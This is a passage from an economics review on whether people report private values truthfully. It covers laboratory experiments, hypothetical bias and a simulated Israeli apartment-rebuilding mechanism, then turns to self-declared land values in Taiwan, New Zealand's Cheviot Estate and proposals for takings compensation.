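Barberà and Dutta (1995) suggested that risk-averse people who know little about the others might tell the truth to protect themselves. Because risk-averse truthfulness depends on this ignorance, people should lie more when they know more about the others. Pais and Pintér (2006), in *School Choice and Information*, tested this with three ways of assigning students to schools and three levels of information. Subjects were much more likely to be honest when they lacked information about the other participants.

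But under two of the three mechanisms, Gale-Shapley and top trading cycles, students can't gain by lying even if they know the other students' preferences, so fear that a lie will backfire can't be the whole explanation. Knowing those preferences may prompt people to look for an advantage.

People often misreport to the Gale-Shapley mechanism. Chen and Sönmez (2006) found that 64 per cent of subjects reported honestly, and Klijn and colleagues (2013) found that between 44 and 65 per cent did. Hermstrüwer increased honesty under the mechanism by telling subjects which strategy was best for them (*Procedural Information as a “Game Changer” in School Choice*, 2025).

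Most subjects in these experiments are students, who may not behave like owners. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) compared students with parents, in groups of 108 for each treatment. Few subjects reported their true rankings under any of the mechanisms, although everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules first. The two groups differed most clearly when a subject was sure of a place at her favourite school if she listed it first. Students failed to do so 33 per cent of the time and parents 8 per cent. Student samples may therefore exaggerate how often adults misreport when doing so can only hurt them.

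### Misreporting a price when honesty is best

Under the BDM procedure, where a random draw sets the price, misstating one's value cannot help. In *The Role of Confidence in Truthful Revelation of Private Values* (Parkhurst and Nowell, 2014), 27 sellers and 26 buyers stated prices over eight rounds for a mug with an assigned value, for 424 bids in total. They also rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they felt in their role.

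| Subjects | Honest bids by sellers | Honest bids by buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort fell during the session | 13% | 33% |
| Comfort stayed the same or rose | 78% | 80% |

The gap is large, but only seven of the 53 subjects reported a fall in comfort. The experimenters measured comfort but didn't vary it, so bidding badly may also have made subjects less comfortable.

Parkhurst and Nowell conclude that sellers' and buyers' prices converge as confidence rises. Their estimates imply that a seller whose mug is worth $10 to her asks for between $10.00 and $10.30, however confident she is. A buyer who values the mug at $10 offers about $8.70 if she rates her comfort at 5 and about $9.70 if she rates it at 10. So the gap came mainly from nervous buyers who offered too little. Sellers, whose position is closer to an apartment owner's, hardly overstated on average. The evidence that confidence narrows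 the gap is weak (p ≈ 0.17).

Sellers and buyers also learned what the mug was worth to people on the other side of the market, which made no difference to their best bid. They bid honestly slightly less often when they saw an exact list of values than when they saw a range, but the estimated difference is less than two standard errors from zero.

Confusion may also distort how cautious people appear. James (2011), in *Incentive compatible elicitation procedures*, reversed the BDM procedure for 56 students. In one version, a subject had some cash and stated the lowest chance of winning $2 that she would accept in exchange. A random draw then set the actual chance, and she swapped if it was higher than her stated one. In some rounds she had either no cash or $2, and each of these rounds had a single right answer whatever her attitude to risk. The instructions said that honesty was in her interest.

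| | Exactly right, early | Exactly right, late | Within one point, early | Within one point, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up cash for a gamble | 32% | 64% | 50% | 96% |
| Takes a payment to cover a gamble | 42% | 42% | 68% | 75% |

In the early rounds, subjects who missed the right answers also seemed to have more extreme attitudes to risk, but this link disappeared with practice. In an earlier experiment with the ordinary BDM procedure, James had found that sellers who made such mistakes seemed to like risk and buyers who made them seemed to avoid it. A seller who asks $1.20 for an even chance of $2 may like risk, or she may just be haggling. So it would be unwise to use a quick laboratory measure of risk aversion to predict which owners would tell a risky lie.

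In the largest of these studies, *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024) recruited more than 3,800 people online for three experiments. In one, subjects stated the lowest price they would accept for a card worth a fixed sum of money, so its value was certain and the right price for a $2 card was $2. The researchers varied the card's value, the range of possible prices and the way they paid people.

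Subjects misbid less when the card was worth more, and misbid by larger amounts when the range of prices was wider. Their mistakes didn't depend on whether the experimenters paid for every round or only one, or on whether payment was certain, left to chance or hypothetical. Replacing BDM with a second-price auction reduced misbidding, but the payment method again made no difference.

Subjects were more likely responding to the look of the task than to the cost of lying, since a longer scale leaves more room for a wrong answer. A wider range does lower the average cost of a given lie. If offers for Lena's bicycle ran up to 1,200 instead of 600, stating 310 instead of 300 would cost her 0.04 on average instead of 0.08. But if subjects had been weighing such costs, removing the payments altogether should have made them more careless. A RAT mechanism relies on agents noticing that a lie could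 cost them something, and these subjects seem to have given costs little attention.

### When choices and stated values disagree

People misstate prices even when they gain nothing by it, so researchers might prefer to observe their choices. But choices and stated values often disagree. In experiments on risk, people tend to choose the safer of two options but put a higher price on the riskier one. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that ordinary inconsistency can produce the same pattern without any strategic motive or change in preferences.

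Suppose 100 people can have either $14 for certain or a 50% chance of $30. Sixty slightly prefer the $14 and forty strongly prefer the gamble. Everyone makes mistakes, but setting a price is harder than choosing, so people with a slight preference make more mistakes when they price the gamble than when they choose.

| | Prefer the $14 (60 people) | Prefer the gamble (40 people) | Total who seem to prefer the $14 |
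|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the $14 | 57 | 2 | 59 |
| Price the gamble below $14 | 33 | 2 | 35 |

Most people in the group choose the $14 over the gamble, but most also price the gamble above $14. This happens even though nobody's preference has changed and each person is more likely than not to express their real preference under either method.

O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of the two totals are possible if preferences are stable. Even under their strictest assumptions about mistakes, stable preferences allow half of all conceivable combinations. They compared the possible combinations with the results of 323 earlier experiments and of 424 others in which the same people had both chosen and set prices. In 70 to 80 per cent of the experiments, people seemed more cautious when choosing, but only 20 per cent of the earlier experiments and 12 per cent of the others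 were statistically incompatible with stable preferences.

Comparing group totals is a weak test, though. O'Donoghue and colleagues matched each person's choices with the same person's prices and, assuming that preferences and mistakes are both normally distributed, rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of data. People seemed more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups, and more cautious when setting prices in the rest. A rejection may also mean that the distributions are not normal.

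A developer therefore couldn't tell from an owner's choices whether she was lying. If she says her balcony is worth 200,000 shekels but turns down an imaginary flat that has a balcony and costs 150,000 more, she may be exaggerating or may have made a mistake in one of the answers.

### The untested premise

None of these experiments directly tests RAT's premise that people will tell the truth if they see that a lie might leave them worse off. Kyropoulou and colleagues come closest, because they told their subjects that a dishonest cut might lose them points. But they had no comparison group for whom the same lie was safe, and their subjects had a reason to experiment.

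A direct test could offer two groups of subjects a chance to lie, with the same average gain in each group. In one group, overstating a value would earn a subject 50 half the time and nothing otherwise. In the other, it would earn 60 half the time and lose 10 otherwise. Each subject would play once, with strangers whose values she didn't know. If the premise is right and subjects refuse any lie that could leave them worse off, only the first group would lie. If subjects weigh gains against losses, nearly as many would lie in the second group. Reducing the possible loss from 10 to 1, with the average gain held constant, would separate the two explanations further, because subjects who avoid all risk would still refuse to lie.

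An experiment could test Hartman and colleagues' RAT-degree in a similar way, by telling subjects some of the others' reports. Agents who avoid all risk would report honestly until they knew enough to lie safely, and would then all start lying at the same point. Pais and Pintér's subjects became less honest with more information, but most of the mechanisms they faced were truthful, so the information could rarely have made lying worthwhile.

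## A survey of apartment owners and a simulated rebuilding

Klein Elmalem and colleagues asked 45 apartment owners from a commercial internet panel how much features such as a balcony or a view change the value of an apartment, rather than assigning values as in a laboratory experiment. They then used the answers to simulate a rebuilding project. The respondents had nothing to gain from their answers, so the exercise can show whether people are able to fill in the form and how fair the results would be, but not whether owners would fill it in honestly.

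### Questions that drew impossible answers

The features came from appraisers' practice in rebuilding projects and from Yad2, an Israeli website that lists second-hand apartments. The paper's text gives 18 features, but a footnote and the results list 19. One entry is "directions of exposure" in the footnote and "air conditioning" in the results, so it isn't clear what respondents were valuing there.

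The 28 apartments, some old and some new, came from real projects in Jerusalem and Haifa. The researchers recorded each one's size, price per square metre and features. When the records didn't mention a feature, they tossed a virtual coin to decide whether the apartment had it. The features include both a high floor and a low floor, so an apartment with gaps in its record could be assigned both.

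The early pilots asked about features in isolation, for example how much a balcony adds to the value of an apartment. People often answered more than 90 per cent. Under the multiplicative formula, ten such features would multiply an apartment's price by about 600. Respondents may have been using the percentage to rate how important the feature was. The final version described a particular apartment, worth 1 million without a balcony, and asked what the respondent would pay for the same apartment with one. This produced lower and steadier answers.

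Nobody had a reason to exaggerate in either version, so the large early figures came from the wording. Sun (2026), in *Estimating Demand for a New Product*, distinguishes this kind of misreporting from strategic misreporting and from the effects of a hypothetical setting. Sun also warns that a figure mentioned in a question can pull answers towards it, and suggests varying the figure at random. The 1 million in the owners' survey could have done this.

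The two wordings also differ in meaning. Someone who says what a balcony adds to an apartment's value may be estimating its effect on the market price, as an appraiser would, but the mechanism requires what the balcony is worth to her.

### Squeezing the answers

Some respondents still gave nearly 100 per cent for more than ten features, and some computed values passed 10 million. Klein Elmalem and colleagues kept these people in the data and rescaled their answers. For each owner, they found the apartment whose features multiplied its base price by the most. If that multiple, w, was above 2, they replaced every factor ρ that the owner had given with

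ρ^(log 2 / log w)

so that the largest multiple became exactly 2. They treated extremely low multiples in a similar way. If w is 4, for instance, the exponent is one half and each factor becomes its square root. An owner who added 44 per cent for a balcony then counts as having added 20.

The rule was meant for extreme answers, but modest ones can trigger it too, because eight features at 10 per cent each multiply the price by 2.14. It can also turn the highest claims into the lowest. An owner who claims 90 per cent for each of ten features in her best apartment ends up with about 7 per cent for each, while a neighbour who claims 10 per cent for each of seven features keeps the full 10.

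Strong tastes may be genuine, in which case the rule misrepresents them. Suppose an owner's features make a 3 million apartment worth 12 million to her and a 5 million apartment worth 10 million. Rescaling reduces these values to 6 million and about 7.1 million, so the mechanism would rank the second apartment higher even though she prefers the first.

The rescaling was a way to clean survey data, not a proposed part of the mechanism. But anyone who ran the mechanism with real owners would probably get similar answers and need a similar rule, which would change what owners gain by lying. The theorem about owners who report before seeing the plans doesn't cover this, because it assumes the mechanism uses the factors as reported.

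Rescaling discourages some lies. An owner whose answers are over the limit gains nothing by squaring all her factors, because the formula reverses the squaring. If she raises only the factor for a balcony, and her best apartment has one, rescaling shrinks all her other factors, as with the scaled reports in the free-goods mechanism.

Rescaling limits how far an owner can overstate the value of a garden that only her old home has, but it doesn't make the lie risky. Suppose her old home has a base price of 2 million shekels, its features raise its true value to her to 2.4 million, and none of her multiples is above 2. She can overstate the garden's value until the home appears to be worth 4 million, without changing her values for the new apartments. In a building of ten, where the mechanism pays her 81 per cent of the overstatement, she gains about 1.3 million.

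### Do people value a feature more because they have it?

People often value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. To test for it, Klein Elmalem and colleagues asked respondents which of the features their current home had. They ran a separate regression for each feature, comparing the answers of people who had it with those of people who didn't. These are some of the results, in percentage points of an apartment's price.

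| Feature | Owners' answers compared with other people's | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| View | +12.7 | 0.027 |
| High floor | −10.9 | 0.044 |
| Renovated apartment | −15.6 | 0.084 |
| Natural light | +14.4 | 0.154 |
| Lift | +0.2 | 0.974 |

Only the first two of the 19 differences have p-values below 0.05, and they point in opposite directions. If ownership made no difference and the tests were independent, two or more p-values would still fall below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. Twelve of the 19 differences are negative, the opposite of what an endowment effect would predict. Klein Elmalem and colleagues report no evidence for the effect and add that their sample may be too small to detect it.

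Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because people who love a view are more likely to buy a flat that has one. They would give higher answers whether or not owning the flat had changed how much they value a view.

The question also asked what people would pay to gain a feature, whereas owners in a rebuilding project lose some. *Can Stated Measures of Willingness-to-Accept be Valid?* (Lloyd-Smith and Adamowicz, 2018) cites Tuncel and Hammitt's meta-analysis of 76 studies, in which people demanded, on average, about three times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The form has one number for each feature, so it gives losing an old balcony the same weight as gaining a new one. If losses do weigh more, the form understates what owners give up even when every answer is honest.

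### Fair shares for all, and a great deal of envy

Each simulated building had 45 owners, with valuations from the 45 survey responses. The simulation gave each owner a random old apartment, then assigned the new ones to maximise total value. This requires 45 old and 45 new apartments, and it isn't clear how 28 apartments supplied them.

Klein Elmalem and colleagues compared two sets of payments for the same assignment, one from the Minimum Disproportionality mechanism and one from a linear program that minimizes the largest envy. They averaged the results over ten runs of the simulation, first with the raw answers and then with answers adjusted for the ownership differences. The table gives the results as fractions of the average value of a new apartment, about 6.2 million shekels.

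| Payments that minimise | Ownership adjustment | Largest disproportionality | Largest envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproportionality | No | −0.121 | 1.986 |
| Envy | No | 0.102 | 0.203 |
| Disproportionality | Yes | −0.193 | 3.235 |
| Envy | Yes | 0.076 | 0.212 |

With the raw answers, the mechanism gave every owner about 750,000 shekels more than her fair share. Yet on average across the runs, the most envious owner thought that some neighbour had gained 12.3 million more than she had, roughly the value of two apartments. This is possible because a proportional outcome needn't be envy-free. With 45 owners there are 1,980 comparisons between owners, and the table reports the largest gap.

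The other payments cut the largest envy to about 1.26 million shekels, but part of the money came from at least one owner who ended up 630,000 short of her fair share. Payments don't change the average disproportionality, so the average owner was still 750,000 above her fair share.

As a compromise, the linear program could minimise envy subject to the condition that nobody falls below her fair share. Since the mechanism's own payments meet that condition, the largest envy would be between 0.203 and 1.986. The paper doesn't try this or report how large any of the payments were. An owner who owed her neighbours several million shekels might not be able to pay, even if the sum was fair.

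The paper's discussion also gives the largest envy as "approximately 50% of an apartment's value", but none of the four figures is close to that. The payments designed to reduce envy leave about 20 per cent, and the others leave 199 or 324 per cent. Even 20 per cent is more than a million shekels, so the conclusion that envy remains high holds despite the error.

### Why fair shares were easy to find

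The surplus of 750,000 shekels looks encouraging, since it means that a proportional outcome existed with room to spare. Where it comes from follows from the definition of disproportionality. Averaged over the owners,

surplus over fair share = sorting gain − attachment

The sorting gain is an owner's value for the new apartment she gets minus her average value for all the new ones. Attachment is her value for her own old apartment minus her average value for all the old ones. In the earlier two-owner example, the sorting gain averages 16.25 and attachment averages 12.5. The difference, 3.75, is the amount each owner received above a fair share.

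The simulation assigned the old apartments at random, so its owners had no particular attachment to their own homes, and nearly all of the surplus was sorting gain. Real owners chose their homes, and many have spent years adapting them. If they valued their own old homes, on average, at over 750,000 shekels more than the building's other apartments, no proportional outcome would exist. That is a wide margin, but the simulation left out owners' attachment to their homes, which is what makes the problem hard for Ruth and Amir.

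The ownership adjustment seems to have widened the margin for a similar reason. Most of the regression differences were negative, so the adjustment usually lowered an owner's value for features that only her simulated old home had and raised it for features that only her real home had. She then seemed to be giving up less than her neighbours were, and the surplus rose from 0.121 to 0.193. An ordinary endowment effect would have reduced the surplus. The adjustment also raised the largest envy under the mechanism by more than 60 per cent, but it relies on 19 estimates, of which 17 could easily be noise.

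Careless answers can also produce a sorting gain. Suppose two owners both value one apartment 1 million above another, but one reports 800,000 and the other 1.2 million. The mechanism gives the better apartment to the second owner and records a surplus of 100,000 each, although their tastes are identical. With 45 owners and 19 features, matching each apartment to whoever gave the most favourable answers will pick out many such mistakes. Some of the 750,000 probably comes from them.

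Real neighbours may also agree more than 45 strangers do, since they all chose the same block, and that would shrink the sorting gain further. But a simulated building that mixes apartments from Jerusalem and Haifa probably has bigger price differences than any real one, which may explain some of the very large envy.

The survey data could also be used to study lying, although Klein Elmalem and colleagues don't do this. If one owner's factor for a balcony were raised by a tenth and the simulation rerun, the change in her outcome would show whether the lie helped her. Repeating this for every owner and feature would show how often lies backfire in a building whose owners have realistic tastes, which the theorem doesn't establish.

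### Answers that cost nothing and answers that pay

The closest evidence on how far such survey answers can be trusted comes from contingent valuation surveys, which ask what people would pay for something that isn't on sale, such as a cleaner river, or what they would accept for losing it. Researchers compare the answers with what people do when real money is involved, and call the difference hypothetical bias.

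For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt found an average overstatement of 21 per cent across 77 studies. The overstatement was larger for more valuable products. They had expected this because people who don't have to pay can name sums they couldn't afford. Few products cost more than an apartment, so the overstatement in the owners' survey may be larger than 21 per cent.

Other reviews give much larger averages. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 valuation studies, finds that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. Kanya (2019) found an average factor of 3.2 for health goods, with individual comparisons ranging from 0.7 to 11.8.

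All these figures concern buyers. Economists long assumed that the bias was worse when people say what they would accept to give something up, as apartment owners do. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, gathered 86 comparisons from 21 studies and found that most showed no bias, or less than is usual for buyers. The impression that the bias was extreme seems to have come from a single study. Their own field experiment with containers of honey found no significant difference between hypothetical and real selling prices.

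This is reassuring about what owners say when nothing depends on their answers, but it doesn't show what they would say if a higher answer brought them more money. Lloyd-Smith and Adamowicz tested that more directly by asking 202 people at a university about selling an hour of their time to sort library books. Each person first said in a survey how likely they were to accept various payments. Everyone knew that the group's answers would influence what happened next, but people were given different explanations of how.

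- Some heard that the answers would help set the payment levels, which gave them a reason to look expensive.
- Others heard that the levels were already fixed and the answers would help decide whether to make an offer at all, which gave them a reason to look cheap.

The survey answers implied that an hour was worth $15.92 to the first group and $12.68 to the second. Everyone then stated a minimum price under BDM, and the two groups' averages were $17.90 and $17.80. So the gap appeared only where an answer could affect the terms.

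When asked about their most important motive, 46 per cent of all participants chose getting a good price and 16 per cent chose getting an offer at all. An apartment owner has both motives at first, because a project that looks too expensive may never go ahead. Once enough neighbours have signed, she can influence only the price. Her incentive is also much stronger than the library volunteers', whose individual answers did not directly affect their pay.

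The two kinds of overstatement are easy to confuse in practice. In *From Hypothetical to Real*, Morone and Tiranzoni (2024) studied sellers on the American television series *Pawn Stars*. The sellers ask for more than they finally accept, and the paper describes the difference as hypothetical bias. But they are haggling over real money, and a high opening price is part of that.

The distinction matters because the usual remedies address only the hypothetical kind. One is "cheap talk", a short script that warns respondents that people tend to exaggerate in surveys, which an owner who exaggerates on purpose already knows. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (2025), examined 12 studies that tested such scripts. Three found that the scripts worked, and four had mixed results.

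Another remedy is to give the answers consequences, which reduced the bias in the studies that Penn and Hu combined in *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018). In an experiment by Lloyd-Smith and Adamowicz, even a one-in-two chance of consequences brought support close to its level in a binding vote. Groups voted on whether everyone would stay for another 30 minutes to fill in a questionnaire, for $3 each. Support was 47 per cent when the vote was purely hypothetical, 69 per cent when it was binding, and 64 per cent when a coin toss decided whether a successful vote would bind.

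This kind of vote rewards honesty under four conditions. People must care about the outcome, the authority must be able to enforce it, the vote must be a single yes-or-no question about one plan, and more votes in favour must never make the plan less likely. Real consequences encourage honesty here because a voter can't change the payment, only the chance of getting it. A developer could put one fixed rebuilding plan to the owners in such a vote. The third condition would fail if they suspected that voting no might bring a better plan. Even if it held, the vote would offer Dana and Noa the same compensation.

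## Declared and appraised values in practice

Homeowners want a low valuation when they are taxed on it and a high one when the government is about to take their home. Some governments have tried to use one incentive to check the other by letting owners declare a value, taxing them on it and reserving the right to buy the property at that price.

### One figure for the tax and the price

Suppose a home is worth 2 million to its owner. She declares a value r and pays 2 per cent of it in tax each year. With probability q, the government takes the home that year and pays her r. Her average result for the year is

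−0.02r + q × (r − 2 million)

Each extra 100,000 that she declares costs her 2,000 in tax and brings her an average of 100,000q in compensation.

| Yearly chance of a taking | Average effect of declaring 100,000 more | Best declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | loses 1,900 | the lowest allowed |
| 2% | none | any |
| 5% | gains 3,000 | the highest allowed |

An owner loses her home in a taking whatever she declares, so her best declaration doesn't depend on what the home is worth to her. Dana and Noa would therefore declare the same figure, as they would for an old apartment that the developer is going to demolish.

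Risk aversion encourages truthful declarations only if the tax rate is close to the chance of a taking. The tax then works like a fairly priced insurance premium, and the declared value is the sum insured. If both are 2 per cent, every declaration gives the owner the same result on average, but only the true value leaves her equally well off whether or not the government takes her home. A risk-averse owner would therefore declare the true value. If the tax is still 2 per cent but the chance of a taking is 0.1 per cent, the premium is twenty times the fair price, and she would declare much less.

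The rule is risk-avoiding truthful (RAT) for any chance of a taking between 0 and 1, if we treat the government's decision as unknown to the homeowner. Understating the home's value leaves her worse off if the government takes the home, and overstating it leaves her worse off if the government doesn't.

The declaration can reveal more if somebody takes the property only when the declared price is attractive. Harberger, in *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America*, proposed publishing the declarations and making owners sell to anyone willing to pay, say, 20 per cent more than the declared value. An owner whose home is worth 2 million could then declare 1.67 million without risking a forced sale below 2 million. *Taxation and Valuation* proposes a similar rule for commercial property. The owner posts a price and pays about 2 per cent of it a year. Each year there is a 2.5 per cent chance that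 the tax authority will auction an option to buy at the posted price.

To see what these rates imply, suppose the highest valuation among buyers is equally likely to be anywhere between 600,000 and 1.6 million, and that the buyer who holds it uses the option whenever that valuation exceeds the posted price.

| Worth to the owner | Best price to post | Understatement |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 800,000 | 0 |
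| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,400,000 | 1,100,000 | 300,000 |

Declaring the true value is best only for the first owner. The chance that somebody would pay more than the property is worth to her is 80 per cent, so her yearly chance of losing it at the true price is 80 per cent of 2.5 per cent, or 2 per cent, which equals the tax rate. Owners who value their property more than most buyers do will understate its value, and those with the strongest attachment will understate it the most. But owners with higher values still declare higher prices, so someone who knew the distribution of what buyers would pay could work out the true values.

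### What Taiwan's landowners declared

Taiwan's 1954 land statute followed the ideas of Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Republic of China. *Policies and Mechanisms on Land Value Capture* (Lam and Tsui, 1998) reports that the statute provided for fair assessment, taxed land on its declared value, let the government buy it at that value, and gave the public the benefit of future increases in value.

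Taiwan Review's *Urban Land Reform* (1964) reports that the government had not yet bought any land at its declared value because of "technical difficulties". Under a revision that year, the government could buy land at the declared price or tax it at the assessed value only if the owner had declared well below the official assessment. Owners of 97 per cent of the urban land covered declared its value within a month.

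| Declared value | Share of declarations |
|---|---|
| Above the assessed value | 0.87% |
| Equal to the assessed value | 34.55% |
| 80 per cent of the assessed value | 64.44% |
| Below 80 per cent | 0.14% |

Officials gave the owners in the last row 15 days to revise their figures, so nearly two-thirds of declarations were at the lowest level that officials accepted without question. Almost all the rest matched the assessment. If owners had declared what their land was worth to them, the figures would have been scattered, with some far above the assessment.

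Chang (2012), in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, studied the system's records from 1954 to 1977, when the declared value was also the compensation for a taking. Most landowners declared less than the market value, although the land was worth at least that much to them. Chang attributes this to the chance of a taking being much lower than the tax rate, as in the worked example. In 1964 the tax started at 1 per cent for small plots with owner-occupied homes. If such a plot was assessed at NT$100,000, declaring 80 per cent of that value saved NT$200 a year in tax but reduced the compensation for a taking by NT$20,000. This saved the owner money on average if the chance of a taking was below 1 per cent a year.

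The landowners told a lie that could have hurt them, because the harm was unlikely. An agent who refused every lie that might backfire would not have told it. The landowners' declarations are better evidence about RAT's premise than laboratory experiments are, because the owners had real property at stake. Some owners, though, may have copied a standard figure without thinking about takings.

Taiwan has since left owners little choice in the value they declare. *Land Value Tax*, a guide for taxpayers, explains that the tax office accepts only declarations between 80 and 120 per cent of an official posted value, and uses 80 per cent of that value for anyone who declares nothing.

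### The estate that New Zealand bought

The New Zealand government bought the Cheviot Estate, a sheep run of about 84,000 acres, after disputing its value with the owners, the trustees of the late William Robinson. New Zealand Parliament's *Cheviot Estate*, a collection of official letters printed in 1893, shows that the trustees valued it at £260,220 for the land tax, while the government's assessors valued it at £304,826. In September 1892 the trustees demanded that the Commissioner of Taxes either accept their figure or buy the estate for that amount. They called this the best proof they could give that they believed in their valuation.

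The Commissioner sent surveyors, who valued the land at £280,767 and the usable improvements at about £20,000. He recommended buying, and the government did. The estate's tax bill was £3,083 a year, so at the same average rate the trustees' figure would have saved them only about £450 a year. If they wanted to keep the estate, they had risked selling it for about £40,000 less than the surveyors' valuation.

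But the family may have wanted to sell. The Commissioner suspected that the way they held the property made them willing to part with it. If so, £260,220 was a price they would accept, not an understatement that went wrong. Under the New Zealand rule, unlike Taiwan's, owners also chose whether to offer their property for sale, so only those prepared to sell had reason to make the demand.

The *Temuka Leader*'s pro-government editorial *The Cheviot Estate* defended the purchase as a deterrent, on the grounds that every large landowner would have tried the same thing if ministers had given way. NZHistory's *Cheviot Estate taken over by government* describes Cheviot as the first of 209 estates that the Crown bought for settlement by 1911.

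### Declaring a price after the government has chosen the site

Owners in Taiwan declared values when a taking was unlikely, so they understated them. Bell and Parchomovsky (2007), in *Taking Compensation Private*, propose asking only those owners whose property the government has announced it wants. The government then either pays the price the owner names or gives up the taking. If it gives up, the owner pays property tax on a figure derived from her price. If she ever sells for less than her price, adjusted for changes in local house prices, she must also pay the government the shortfall.

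In Bell and Parchomovsky's example, a family values its home at $400,000 when the market price is $300,000. They argue that the family won't name a price below $400,000, because it would lose by selling for less than the home is worth to it. They also argue that it won't name a higher price, because of the tax and the limit on resale. This second claim depends on the numbers. Suppose the family names $500,000, the tax is 2 per cent a year and the family stays for ten years. Ignoring interest, it gains $100,000 if the government buys at that price and loses $20,000 in extra tax if the government doesn't buy. The family gains on average by overstating if the chance that the government will still buy is more than one in six.

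The resale limit is a stronger deterrent, since a family that later sold for $300,000 would owe $200,000 instead of $100,000. But it does little to deter families that expect to stay for life, who are likely to be the most attached to their homes. It can also penalize honest families, since one that truthfully named $400,000 would owe $100,000 if illness or a new job forced it to sell for $300,000. Bell and Parchomovsky acknowledge that their rule doesn't set incentives exactly.

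The rule would be harder to apply to a block of flats. A government may be able to route the road around a house it finds too expensive, but a developer can't demolish a building without acquiring every flat.

### What an appraiser leaves out

Klein Elmalem and colleagues note that a common solution in Israeli rebuilding projects is to hire an appraiser to set market values for the old apartments. These may differ from the owners' own values. In the two-owner example, owner 1 thinks that owner 2's old apartment is worth 50 more than her own, and owner 2 thinks that his is worth 100 more than hers. Suppose the Minimum Disproportionality mechanism uses the owners' values for the new apartments and an appraiser's values for the old ones. The table shows how far each owner would then be from a fair share, judged by that owner's own values.

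| Appraiser's gap between the old apartments | Payment from owner 1 to owner 2 | Owner 1 | Owner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 41.25 above | 33.75 below |
| 50 | 28.75 | 16.25 above | 8.75 below |
| 75 | 41.25 | 3.75 above | 3.75 above |
| 100 | 53.75 | 8.75 below | 16.25 above |

Both owners get a fair share only if the appraiser's gap is between 67.5 and 82.5. An appraiser who treated two flats of the same size as equal in value would leave owner 2 with far less than a fair share. A gap of 75, the average of the owners' own gaps, gives the same payment as when both report honestly, but an appraiser has no way of learning that average.

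Appraisers also disagree about market value itself. Bell and Parchomovsky describe a study of 2,409 parcels in Nassau County, New York, that the county took wholly or partly between 1960 and 1964. In the more complicated cases the county hired a second appraiser, and only about half of the second appraisals came within 10 per cent of the first. About 86 per cent of completed takings ended in a settlement, and in 88 per cent of these settlements the owner received less than the county's average appraisal of the land. Bell and Parchomovsky suggest that risk-averse owners accept less to avoid an unlucky appraisal.

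Danzon's study of Chicago in the 1960s found both underpayment and overpayment. A parcel worth $7,000 brought its owner about $5,000, one worth $13,000 brought roughly its value, and one worth $40,000 might bring two or three times its value. Owners with more at stake hired better lawyers, while the city's lawyers earned the same salary regardless of the case.

Chang found property assessments in New York City "very whacky". In *Empire Building and Fiscal Illusion* (2009), Chang also examined compensation that officials set in Taiwan. Chang's two Taiwanese studies found that owners systematically received too little, whether they had declared the value themselves or officials had assessed it.

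### Market value or the owner's own value

American courts define "just compensation" as market value, mainly for practical reasons. According to Bell and Parchomovsky, the Supreme Court explained in 1979 that it is very hard to assess what a particular property is worth to an individual. Courts can't check an owner's claim, and they expect her to exaggerate. The Court has also given a reason of principle, holding in 1949 that an owner's loss from her special need for a property or attachment to it is part of "the burden of common citizenship".

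Some economists think that even market-value compensation is too high, because it encourages owners to invest in land that the government is likely to take.

Bell and Parchomovsky argue that the government should pay owners what their property is worth to them. They think market value is unfair because it leaves a few owners bearing a cost that the public should share, which the Court has said compensation is meant to prevent. They also think it is inefficient, because a government that doesn't pay for all the harm it causes may take too much land, and owners who expect to lose have reason to fight projects that would benefit everyone. Market value also leaves out what residents lose when a whole neighbourhood is destroyed. Detroit took more than a thousand homes, several churches, a hospital and over a hundred businesses in the Poletown district for a General Motors plant, and residents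 received nothing for the loss of their community.

The disagreement over personal value is mostly about whether anyone can measure it, and less about whether it counts. Judge Posner, whom Bell and Parchomovsky quote, acknowledged that many owners value their property above its market price because of relocation costs, sentimental attachment or special needs, but held that the Constitution doesn't require the government to pay for that extra value.

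Several scholars have proposed compromises. Fennell would let owners declare up to twice market value if they gave up the right to argue that a taking had no public use. The cap limits exaggeration but doesn't discourage it, so most owners might declare the full double. In a later book, Chang calls market value the least bad standard and proposes adding bonuses for properties with high personal value, such as homes where people have lived for a long time.

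Owners couldn't inflate these bonuses by lying if a public register recorded how long they had lived in their homes. But the bonuses would compensate only for the attachment that people typically feel after that many years. If Dana and Noa had lived in their homes equally long, they would receive the same bonus. A reviewer on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, praises the book but asks whether churches and small businesses should qualify and how the amounts would be calculated. The reviewer concludes that if compensation is bound to be inaccurate, governments should take less property.

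### What a refusal reveals

Owners in a rebuilding project can refuse, unlike owners in a taking. As in Dana's case, an owner who turns down a final offer shows that she would rather keep her home, provided her refusal would end the project.

This sets a minimum on the combined value of keeping the flat and avoiding two moves and several years in temporary housing. She may instead object to a neighbour's better deal.

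The offer is rarely final, though. Suppose Noa's home is worth 2 million shekels to her and the developer offers 2.5 million. If she refuses, the developer may raise the offer to 3 million, or give up and leave her with her home. If she thinks the chance of a higher offer is above one half, she expects to do better on average by refusing. Her refusal is a claim that the home is worth more than 2.5 million to her, so she has overstated its value by at least half a million without naming a figure.

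Holding out is risky for Noa because she could lose a project that would gain her half a million shekels. An owner who refused every risk would sign any offer she preferred to her old home. Owners who accept some risk can together ask for too much and lose a good project. Suppose ten owners must all agree, and each names how much she wants above her home's value. The total premium the developer can afford is equally likely to be any amount from zero to 5.5 million shekels, and the developer drops the project if the owners' demands add up to more.

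If each owner chooses her best demand given the others' demands, each asks for 500,000. The total is 5 million, so the project goes ahead only one time in eleven, and each owner gains about 45,000 on average. If each asked for 275,000, it would go ahead half the time and each would gain about 137,000 on average. They ask for too much because each owner keeps all of any increase in her own demand, while all ten bear the greater risk that the project fails.

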